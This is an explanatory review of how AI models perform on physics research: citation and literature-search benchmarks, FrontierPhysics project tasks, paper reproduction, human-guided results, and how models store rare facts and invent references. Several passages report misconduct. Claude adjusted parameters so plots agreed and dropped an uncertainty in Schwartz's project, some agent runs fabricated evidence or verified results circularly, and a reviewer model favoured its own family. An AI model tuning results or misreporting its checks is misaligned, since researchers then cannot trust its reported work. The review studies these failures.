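A summary is much easier to check if each claim points to the passage that supports it. *BioPhys-Bridge* (Xu, 2026) tests whether models can cite such passages, using 500 cases drawn from biophysics papers. Fifty of the cases are reserved for testing and provide 154 tasks. In each task, the model sees 48 numbered passages from a paper and must answer a question and list the passages that support its answer.

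The score, F1, combines precision (the share of cited passages that are correct) with recall (the share of correct passages that the model cites). If a model cites both correct passages and three incorrect ones, its precision is 40%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.57. Some correct passages were missing from the 48, so even a perfect model could average only about 0.92.

| Model | F1 for cited passages | Answers with no usable citation |
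|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.36 | 0 of 154 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.32 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.29 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.22 | 21 |
| Simple word matching | 0.19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.11 | 127 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.01 | 151 |

The lowest scores mainly reflect missing passage numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave usable citations for only 27 tasks, but its average F1 on those works out to about 0.63, higher than any model's overall score. Those 27 may have been easier than the rest. Missing citations don't fully explain the low scores, though. Leaving out Opus 4.8's 18 empty answers raises its score only from 0.24 to 0.27.

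The reference citations may also be too narrow. A paper can state the same result in its abstract, its main text and a table, and a model may lose marks for citing a different passage from the one in the reference. Experts reviewed the test cases, but nobody independently labelled the supporting passages a second time. Each task also draws on a single paper, so the test can't show whether a model can weigh one paper against another. None of the seven models tested is among the strongest now available.

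### Curated libraries and open web search

Web search often misses much of a literature. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had five tools look for the 102 Spanish plume articles, the best found 42, and all five together found 57. Access was a large part of the problem. After the team logged in to their university library, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Logging in also got the tools past some websites that had blocked them, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from subscriptions.

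*TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that agents find by searching with those that experts cite in surveys. The best agent in the original test found only 21% of the cited papers, and none of the three newer agents tested later found more than 25%.

However, web search can bring in relevant papers that the people choosing a library would have missed. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared searches by people and by models for eight research projects. In mid-2025, ChatGPT Deep Research listed 157 references. Only 18 matched the experts' choices, but the experts judged another 119 relevant, so 87% of the list was useful.

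The same study found that references have become more accurate. Of the references that the mid-2025 models gave and the experts hadn't chosen, 3% didn't exist and 64% had at least one wrong detail, such as the author or the year. Hell and colleagues tested ChatGPT Pro 5.5 on only one project, in July 2026. It made no such mistakes, but it found only four of the 14 papers that the expert had chosen.

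A curated library solves the problem of access and keeps out popular articles, but its contents depend on the choices of whoever assembled it. The newest review behind the cuprate library, for example, dates from 2020. A library also doesn't guarantee that a model will judge the evidence well. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tested agents built on open models with questions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. The agents mostly failed when they didn't find the right source, and they tended to overstate its conclusions even when they had it. Retrieval also doesn't help every model, and in one test on fusion physics it made no significant difference to a frontier model.

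A researcher can combine the two approaches by searching the web with library access, having someone who knows the field choose the papers, and giving the model only those. Al Kalbani and colleagues also recommend asking for a table with a quotation and page number for each article, because a program can check every entry. When they did this, all the quotations from Codex and Claude Code matched the articles word for word, while NotebookLM had altered seven of its 101. It still took an expert to notice when a sentence was outdated or wrong, because the program could confirm only that it was in the article.

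## Carrying out a whole research project

Besides solving well-posed problems, physicists have to read the background literature, choose a method, decide which checks to run and write up the result. *FrontierPhysics* tests agents on all of this, and they score low. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems in TheoPhysEval but passed only 23% of its attempts at whole projects in FrontierPhysics.

### What the agents receive and deliver

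Forty-two physicists built the 56 tasks from their own research projects, each of which had taken at least two weeks. They reported an average of about 270 days per project but only about 140 hours of research (just over 8,000 hours in total), so most of those days must be elapsed time rather than time spent working. Four of the tasks come from papers published in *Nature*.

One task concerns a row of strontium atoms under a laser. As the laser's detuning (its offset from the atoms' natural frequency) changes, the atoms switch from a disordered arrangement to an ordered one. The agent has to find the detuning at which a long row would switch, but its simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms. It therefore has to measure the small system, build an accurate model, simulate longer rows and extrapolate. A one-page proposal lists research questions but doesn't give the method. Reviewers check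 that each prompt omits whatever a competent researcher should be able to work out.

The agent works alone for up to ten hours. It must deliver its numerical results and a paper that would meet the standards of a peer-reviewed journal.

### How the organisers score a run

A program compares the numerical results with reference values, and in some tasks it also runs the agent's code on hidden test cases. A reviewer agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol then reads the paper, the code and the record of the agent's work, and grades them using a rubric written by the task's author.

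Some of the rubric's criteria are "blockers", which the author considers essential to the scientific validity of the work. A run either meets a blocker or fails it. Each of the other criteria has a weight w from 1 to 10 and earns a mark s of 0, 1 or 2. If the run passes every numerical test and every blocker, its score is:

100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / 2(w₁ + w₂ + …)

Otherwise the score is zero.

In the strontium task, the criteria that aren't blockers include model construction (weight 8), extrapolation quality (8), literature synthesis (5) and choice of sources (2). Suppose these were the only ones, and a run earned marks of 2, 1, 1 and 2. The weighted sum would be 16 + 8 + 5 + 4 = 33 out of a possible 46, for a score of 72. Now suppose the same paper assigns the transition to the wrong universality class, the family of transitions that share its mathematical behaviour. Getting the class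 right is a blocker, so the score drops from 72 to zero.

### The results

Each model attempted every task three times, for 168 runs per model. The table shows six of the 22 models, at their highest reasoning effort.

| Model | Runs with correct numbers | Runs passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all three times | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 25 of 56 | 8 | $27 |
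| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 17 | 9 | $27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 17 | 6 | $5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 10 | 1 | $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% | 7 | 2 | $10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7.1% | 4.2% | 5 | 0 | $13 |

Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 runs, the most of any model, but its lead over Astra isn't statistically significant. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's pass rate is 18% to 37%, allowing for the fact that runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

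Many runs with correct numbers still failed because the model missed a blocker. Opus 5.5 had correct numbers in 77 runs but missed a blocker in 31 of them. Gemini 4 Argon missed one in almost three quarters of its numerically correct runs.

These rates are rising fast. GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 7% of its runs here, despite scoring about 88% on the corrected CritPt challenges. The newer Astra passed three times as many, and Opus 5.5 passed almost three times as many as Opus 5.

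### Where Astra's projects went wrong

The task authors analysed all 168 runs that Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting, and the organisers checked their reports. A run could have several labels. Of the 143 failed runs, 48% lacked rigorous reasoning, 34% showed weak expert intuition, 27% had problems with the literature and 26% missed or misunderstood instructions. The published labels record mistakes in the physics itself in only 26 runs, and fabricated evidence in two.

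One common failure of rigour was circular self-verification, in which an agent tests a result with a method that relies on the same assumption. In a chemical physics task, Astra simulated many candidate designs differently from the task's reference, which changed the set of designs that counted as high-yield. It then checked its results with the model that had produced them, so the check would have succeeded whether or not the simulations were right. The same mistake is possible in the Page-time problem, where an agent that minimises a length instead of an area can rerun its program at ever higher precision and get perfect agreement each time. To find the error, it would have to test the method on a case whose answer it knew from elsewhere.

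Astra also failed to test its methods on awkward cases. In one astrophysics task, it had to measure a characteristic scale in the distribution of galaxies. Its program returned a precise value even for data that contained no such scale.

The lapses in intuition were often practical. For a task on soldering circuit boards, Astra built a model to predict faults, but its predicted risk of short circuits did not change when the amount of solder paste was clearly risky. In a task on glass, all three runs passed every numerical test but left out a required comparison between two models.

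It can be hard to tell whether an agent lacked intuition or its instructions were unclear. The strontium task's author expected the agent to infer from one phrase in the proposal which approximation to use, and marked Astra down for missing the hint. But the final review describes the assumption behind that phrase as unclear. An author who has spent months on a project may easily mistake an unstated requirement for common sense.

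### Checks on the grading

The same review found nine runs wrongly marked as failures. In one, the grading software lost a minus sign while reading the paper and rejected a correct energy value. Counting these nine as passes would raise Astra's pass rate at that setting from 14.9% to 20.2%. The organisers repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected runs, and the published figure for that setting is 19.6%. They did not audit other models' runs this way, so some of their pass rates may be slightly too low.

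The organisers also had the reviewer agent mark the authors' own papers or reports, which were available for 33 tasks. These averaged 96.2%, excluding blockers. The reviewer applied at least one blocker to 20 of them, and three failed one, which would have given them a score of zero under the test's rules. Astra passed one of those three tasks in all three of its runs. Some blockers evidently reject work that its own author considers sound. No physicists attempted the tasks under the agents' conditions for comparison.

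Claude Opus 5.5 was a second reviewer for the first round of runs. It agreed closely with GPT-5.6 Sol on Astra's runs, passing 26 to Sol's 25. It passed 44 of its own runs to Sol's 37, so it seems biased towards its own family of models. Sol showed no such bias towards Astra, although both come from OpenAI.

### An earlier test with more mistakes in the physics

In *PRL-BENCH*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 recent theoretical papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks. Each task states a goal but not how to reach it, and has several parts with checkable answers. Six models attempted each task five times. They could run code but not search the web, where they might have found the original paper.

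Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 44 points out of 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 37. The scores include credit for partial answers and intermediate steps, so a score of 44 doesn't mean that the model completed 44% of the tasks.

For most of the models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong concept or formula, and another 20% to 30% were mistakes in calculation. Opus 4.6 mostly failed by giving incomplete or unsupported answers. Mistakes in the physics were fairly rare among Astra's errors. Web search may explain some of the difference, since an agent can look up a formula it doesn't know. But Astra solved 92% of the TheoPhysEval problems without web search, so newer models probably also know more physics. If so, their knowledge has improved faster than their ability to check their own work, though the two teams labelled errors differently and studied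 different tasks.

### Reproducing published results

An agent that reproduces a published result doesn't have to choose a question, and the paper describes most of the method. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this task with machine-learning papers. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry, materials science and robotics, where the agent also has to operate specialised simulation software.

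The agent gets the paper and a statement of the result to reproduce, and submits programs that should regenerate the evidence. The evaluators delete the agent's output, rerun the programs from scratch and mark only the new output. A typical rubric has about 38 criteria, and a full reproduction requires more than 90% of the marks.

GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results (14%), the most of the ten models tested. Its average mark was much higher, at 59%. It earned 73% of the marks for setting up the simulation, 69% for running it, and 53% for validation (processing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim). For 71 of the results, no model achieved a full reproduction. Across all ten models, 304 attempts earned at least 80% for both setting up and running the simulation, but only 53 of those were full reproductions.

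For example, on a task about feeding light into an optical chip, Astra got full marks for running the simulation but only 42% for validation. Wu and colleagues found that simulations often ran without trouble but led to wrong conclusions because the agent had set a parameter wrongly or extracted the wrong quantity from the output.

An expert had already reproduced each result with the same software, so the tasks were possible. The experts spent about ten hours per task, including the time to write and test the rubric, while Astra averaged six hours per attempt. Two experts reviewed each task, but the audits of physics tests suggest that some failures were still marked wrongly. The 90% threshold is also demanding, since an attempt that earns 89% of the marks may be useful to a researcher who can supply the rest.

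### Three results that people guided

Physicists have already published results they obtained with the help of models. In these cases, people did some of the work that agents handle badly.

For his experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, Schwartz chose a project suitable for a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could do himself and could check at every step. It concerned the shape of the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists describe that shape with a single number, and the usual approximations break down at one point in that number's distribution. Schwartz asked several frontier models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then had three models draft a plan, which grew to 102 tasks, and guided Claude through it with text prompts.

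Claude did the calculations, ran the simulations and wrote the paper. By the third day it had produced a 20-page draft that looked professional, but Schwartz found that it had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. In one plot it had dropped a source of uncertainty that seemed too large and then smoothed the curve. The worst error was in the formula the whole paper depended on, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz took hours to identify this problem. Claude then corrected the formula and redid the calculations after a short prompt.

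Claude also failed to identify which of the field's standard checks to run, though each check took only about five minutes once Schwartz named it. Models from OpenAI and Google helped check the work, but Schwartz found terms that all three models had missed.

People also chose the question behind *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). An amplitude is a quantity from which physicists calculate how likely a particle process is. OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*, which describes a sequel about gravity, defines helicity as the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion. Textbook arguments suggest that if exactly one particle has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero at the simplest level of approximation. The gluon paper finds exceptions in a special arrangement of the particles' momenta.

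The physicists worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand. The number of terms grows roughly as n! for n gluons, so this approach soon becomes impractical. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions, noticed a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved it, and the physicists checked it by hand against known relations between amplitudes. The model's contribution was a real but narrow discovery. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that, with more than three particles, these amplitudes vanish outside the special arrangement. The original paper leaves open what part they play in the wider theory.

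The third case needed much less guidance. In August 2026, Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on amplitudes, publicly challenged AI companies in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026). One of the problems he listed was to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Each loop makes the answer more precise and the calculation far harder. *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026) gives the previous record as eight loops. Von Hippel expected the ninth loop to take too much computing power without a new technique.

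Staff at Anthropic chose this problem from the list, and Claude Science, the company's research platform, solved it for about $1,000. In 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field*, von Hippel explains that the model followed a clear recipe physicists had developed over several papers, so no new technique was needed. At least 90% of the computing cost went on running the language model rather than on the calculation. Another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

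Anthropic contacted Lance Dixon, a leading expert on the problem, only after it had the answer. Von Hippel, who hasn't seen the model's logs, says the answer was also particularly easy to verify. Anthropic paid him to write about the result for its site, but he says the payment didn't change his message.

### Why agents solve problems but fail projects

Stricter marking accounts for about 16 of the 75 percentage points between Astra's scores on TheoPhysEval (98%) and FrontierPhysics (23%). Both benchmarks check numbers, but FrontierPhysics also applies blockers. Astra got the numbers right in 39% of its FrontierPhysics runs, and the blockers reduced its score to 23%.

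Small errors could also add up over a long project. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a chain of 72 steps only 23% of the time. If Astra's failures were random slips, with an independent 23% chance of success on each of three runs, it would be expected to pass about 31 of the 56 tasks at least once and fewer than one all three times. It passed 17 at least once and nine all three times. Differences in task length would produce part of this pattern, but Astra also tended to repeat its mistakes. In a task on a quantum dot, a tiny trap for electrons, all three runs left out the same physical effect.

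Physicists and journalists have suggested reasons that concern physics itself. Kagan-Kans points out that physics, unlike mathematics, has to be tested by experiment. That matters for discoveries about nature, but it can't explain these scores, because the organisers supplied the agents' data and simulations. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), argues that AI is taking over calculations that can be clearly checked, for example against a known answer or with a proof checker, but can't yet handle questions that lack such a check. The nine-loop result fits this account. PaperBenchX fits it less well, since most attempts fail even though each paper states the values that the agent should reproduce.

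The best-supported explanation is that a well-posed problem already contains much of the expert's judgement. The physicists who wrote TheoPhysEval's problems had decided which quantity to calculate and made sure that it had a definite answer. In a project, the agent has to make such decisions itself and notice when one of them was wrong. Schwartz's experience shows this difference especially clearly, because Claude could fix the central formula and run the standard checks as soon as he told it to, but didn't see the need on its own. That was an older model, but the review of Astra's runs found the same weakness. Astra also had time for more checks, since half of its runs at the highest effort setting used about an hour or less of the ten hours allowed.

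### Choosing the question

People chose the question in all of these tests and cases, so the pass rates don't measure how well a model chooses problems. The intuition Astra lacked was of a narrower kind, such as knowing which source of error matters most in an experiment.

Von Hippel's rule of thumb is that if you can't solve a problem but think that someone from another field or a better programmer could, AI probably now can too. He doesn't think quantum gravity is such a problem, because a solution depends on which awkward consequences physicists are willing to accept, and more technical skill wouldn't settle that.

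Researchers could test taste directly by having agents and physicists propose projects in the same field and asking other experts to rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them. The rankings would still be opinions, and it could take years to learn which projects were worth doing.

Physicists have usually acquired this judgement as students, by doing long calculations of the kind that models now do cheaply. Huxiu reports that Suvrat Raju, who coordinated TheoPhysEval, has stopped taking new PhD students for now.

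## How specialist literature is stored in a model

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly as many TheoPhysEval problems without web search as with it, so most of the physics it needed was already in its parameters. Training stores facts through small adjustments to the parameters, not by saving copies of papers. If the same fact comes up often enough in training, these adjustments add up until the model gives the right words a high probability.

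### How a fact gets into the parameters

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed this process one update at a time. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added 120 invented passages, including one about the government of Mars, to its ordinary training text. In one version of the experiment, each passage appeared ten times, with 100 updates between appearances. The team repeatedly measured the probability the model assigned to the missing words in sentences about the passages.

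The probability jumped right after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. Some of each gain remained at the next exposure, so the gains accumulated. If a fact comes up too rarely, the model loses most of each gain before the next exposure. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models remember rare facts poorly.

A model with seven billion parameters gained more from each exposure to a fact than one with a billion. But models late in training gained no more per exposure than models earlier in training. More training text therefore seems to help mainly because it repeats more facts more often, rather than because the model gets better at learning them.

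### Rare facts come last

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether models answer trivia questions better when more of their training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is a rough measure, since in a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, still got about 25% of questions right when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

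People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Its accuracy fell a lot on questions that had had many relevant documents, and was poor both times on questions that had had few. Exposure therefore does cause better answers, though it isn't the only cause. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through training, found that frequency alone didn't determine which ones a model learned or forgot.

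Kandpal and colleagues used the BLOOM models' scores on questions about rare facts to estimate that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well, an estimate that now looks too high.

### How much rare knowledge frontier models have

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the fact. If the model could supply the fact, they counted it as stored. They then asked about the fact without the passage and in both directions, for example where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

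GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. A researcher who gets a wrong answer about an obscure result may therefore get the right one at a higher reasoning effort.

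Even the least-visited Wikipedia page is probably better known than the details of most specialist papers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure facts, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. For some questions, the model had to name a little-known computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. GPT-5.5 scored 83% overall and 67% in the second-hardest tier. In the hardest tier, the leading models scored only 22% to 28%, partly by guessing.

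Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to scores for factual knowledge. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size. Scores on reasoning tests, however, rise quickly from older to newer models of the same size. A small new model may therefore match a large old one on reasoning but score far lower on factual knowledge.

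Li also found that, on average, the models tested recognised researchers with fewer than 100 citations 7% of the time and those with at least 10,000 citations 59% of the time. Citations explained only part of the variation. Models recognised specialists in programming languages 44% of the time and computer architects only 18%, although the architects had slightly more citations. Li suspects that the difference comes from tutorials, course materials and blog posts. If that is right, how much information a model stores about a field depends partly on how much people write about that field's papers.

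### Two bits per parameter

A model's storage capacity is easier to measure with facts whose information content is known exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up biographies of up to 20 million people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits (2^16 is 65,536). Specifying one of 300 universities takes about eight bits. Everything about a person except the name takes 47.6 bits.

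They trained models only on these biographies and used the models' errors to calculate how many bits the models had stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored at most about two bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about one. Li cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

At two bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could hold 200 billion bits, or 25 gigabytes. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) used keywords to collect about 1.3 million documents related to fusion research, containing about 17 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 68 gigabytes of text, nearly three times what the model could hold.

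But most of that text isn't new information. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets, a biography uses about 550 bytes of text to convey six bytes of facts. They also estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. At that density, the fusion collection (about 13 billion words) would contain about nine billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes, which is just over 4% of the model's capacity. The collection would still fit if research papers were ten times as dense.

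This is only a rough calculation. The estimate of two bits comes from synthetic facts and from models with at most half a billion parameters, so applying it to 100 billion means extrapolating 200-fold. A model may also be able to derive one formula from another, which it can't do with random birth dates. And the same parameters have to hold grammar, programming and every other field.

Useless text in the training data can reduce how much a model stores from the useful text. When seven out of every eight training tokens were useless, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about a twentieth as much from facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the useless text. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, the reduction was a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address might mark a reliable source, lowered the reduction for facts that appeared 100 times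 from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

### Why a model can suddenly memorise a specialised dataset

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies into ordinary web text and found sharp thresholds. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training text, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. When the mixture was fixed and model size increased, accuracy also stayed near zero at first and then rose quickly to above 60%.

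The small model had enough capacity to store the biographies. At two bits per parameter, it could hold 140 million bits, while 320,000 biographies of about 47 bits each take up only 15 million. More repetition did not help. With biographies at 20% of the text, the model's accuracy was still near zero after Gu and colleagues had trained it on each one about 3,000 times.

They explain this by treating a fully trained model as one that makes the best possible use of a limited capacity:

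1. A model can store a limited number of bits, and training favours whatever use of them reduces its average loss the most.
2. Let r be the share of biographies in the training text, and p the frequency with which a particular fact comes up within them. Storing one more bit of these facts reduces the average loss by r × p. The benefit stays the same for every bit until the model has stored all the facts.
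3. Web text is different. If a model spends M bits on it, the loss on web text is C + A/M^α, a power law like the one Kaplan and colleagues found (C, A and α are constants). One more bit reduces the average loss by (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1), and this benefit shrinks as M grows.
4. The first bits all go to web text, because its commonest patterns are worth more than any biography. The biographies get nothing until the two benefits are equal, which happens at M* = [(1 − r)αA/(rp)]^(1/(α+1)).
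5. Past M*, a bit is worth more when the model spends it on biographies. It therefore stores all of them before it learns anything more about web text.

A model that stores none of the facts needs only as many extra bits of capacity as the facts contain to store all of them. If that is a small part of its total capacity, accuracy plotted against model size shows a jump. Raising the mixing ratio r lowers the threshold model size M*, so a small change in the training mixture can also move a model past the threshold.

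The argument predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283 for their web text, so a model ten times as large should learn facts about 19 times as rare. In their experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the figure was about 14. Results from three families of open models tested on real facts from Wikipedia also fitted a power law, though its slope varied between families.

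It also predicts that discarding some specialist data can help, because the rest then comes up more often. This held for the 410-million-parameter model, which had learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies but reached 37% accuracy when the team discarded half of them.

Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they mixed in examples of how to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to isolated facts. The jumps appear when comparing separately trained models, unlike the sudden learning of attention patterns, which happens within a single training run. They would probably be less clear in a real literature, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty and so have different thresholds. A model's knowledge of a whole field could therefore grow smoothly even if it learned each fact suddenly. A fairly small model would learn a formula that appears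 in every review and lecture course, but possibly no model would learn a correction factor in the appendix of one paper.

### Wording, formulas and their use

Remembering a paper's wording, remembering its formula and applying that formula to a new problem are separate abilities, and evidence that a model has one is weak evidence that it has the others.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 could reproduce the bibliographic details of computer science papers almost word for word once a paper had more than about 1,000 citations. But a model can memorise a text without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li describe earlier experiments in which models saw only one biography of each person, with fixed wording. The models could memorise the text word for word but answer almost no questions about it. When the same facts appeared in many different wordings,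 models could answer. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, each exposure to a text helped most with the original sentence, less with a paraphrase, and least with a conclusion that combined several sentences. A model may similarly memorise a result that only one paper states without being able to use it.

The October 2026 study by Radha and colleagues has evidence on formulas and their use in inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until it fuses. Physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote 250 questions, and 22 models attempted each one three times without access to the literature. Three model judges graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Any answer with a critical physics error, such as a wrong equation or unit, could score at most 40 out of 100.

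The table shows average scores for the four best models on two kinds of question.

| Model | Stating the relevant equation | Calculating a number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0 | 58.9 |
| Inkling Small | 72.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 55.3 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 64.9 | 48.5 |

All four models did much better at stating equations than at calculating with them. The judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of the numerical answers, depending on the model. The equation questions and the numerical questions covered different problems, so the results don't show how often a model knew the right equation and then misused it. The study didn't include the strongest models now available, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

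Supplying literature helped only the model that lacked knowledge. Radha and colleagues tried two retrieval systems. Gemma 4, a smaller open model, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one and 49.4 with the other, mostly because it made fewer critical errors. GPT-5.4 went from 63.2 to 63.9 and 64.5, which could easily be chance. It may already have contained most of the information the systems found, and its remaining errors were of a kind that more documents didn't fix.

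One of the study's harder problems shows what such an error looks like. A light fluid pushes against a heavy one, and ripples on the boundary between them grow (physicists call this the Rayleigh–Taylor instability). The ripples start with an amplitude of 1 micrometre and a wavelength of 100. The task is to find the amplitude after 1 and after 3.3 nanoseconds. The textbook formula for ripples that start at rest is:

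η(t) = η₀ cosh(γt)

Here η₀ is the starting amplitude and γ is the growth rate, about 1.6 per nanosecond. The formula correctly gives 2.6 micrometres at the earlier time. At the later time it gives about 100 micrometres, but it only applies while the ripples are small compared with their wavelength. In one of the physicists' two solutions, it stops applying when the amplitude reaches 10 micrometres, after about 1.9 nanoseconds. From then on the ripples grow at a constant speed, and the amplitude at 3.3 nanoseconds is only about 33 micrometres.

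All four leading models recalled a suitable growth formula, but none got the later amplitude right. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the formula no longer applied but didn't calculate the right value. GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra used it at both times without a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol also got the amplitude wrong with retrieval, though retrieval improved its discussion of where the formula fails. Sol reached the right result after the physicists reworded the question to say that the growth changes form. The original wording was arguably unfair because it gave no hint of this change, but real problems rarely include such hints, and much of a specialist's contribution is knowing when a formula stops applying.

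### Invented references

References are a good test of rare knowledge because the details of a particular reference are usually rare, even though the format is very common. A model is trained on millions of references, so it can write a plausible one even for a paper it has barely memorized or one that doesn't exist.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. Across all models, 55% of responses named papers that the team couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a real paper with every detail correct in 55% of its responses. This figure is generous in one respect, because the team counted any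 real paper, whether or not it supported the passage.

When models named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, they got the journal right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the list of authors only 52%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. Experiments on exposure would predict this, since researchers often cite a paper by its first author alone. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the accuracy of titles and first authors rose steadily with a paper's citations, while for less-cited papers models got all the authors' names wrong.

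A model can also decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 52% of its responses, saying it couldn't supply reliable details. It had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10%, though 21% of the references it did supply were invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 15% of the time, and the other 24 models hardly ever did. Li's test has the opposite bias, because it gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Opus 4.8 scored lower on it than Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, probably because it refused more often, not because it knew less.

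Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that systems with search still invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Topaz and colleagues suggest having software copy the complete record from a database, so the model doesn't have to fill in the co-authors.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o wrote from memory. Only 40% to 50% of them existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. A specialist who asks a model for references without search is therefore likely to get papers they already know, and checking that each reference exists won't reveal which papers the model has left out.

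## How models learned to reason in many steps

A physics calculation starts with recalling a formula but can take dozens of operations, each using the result of the one before. Language models got much better at this kind of multi-step reasoning in two stages. In 2022, researchers found that large models solved more problems when prompted to write out their working. Developers then began to train models on solutions the models had written themselves, rewarding those that ended in a right answer.

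### Why writing the steps down helps

A language model has a fixed number of layers, often a few dozen, and runs through them once for each token it writes. Each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence. If the model has to answer immediately, a hard question gets no more computation per token than an easy one.

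A model can get around this limit by writing out its steps. Each intermediate result it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can use the network's full depth for the next step. The text serves as working memory, as paper does for a person doing long division.

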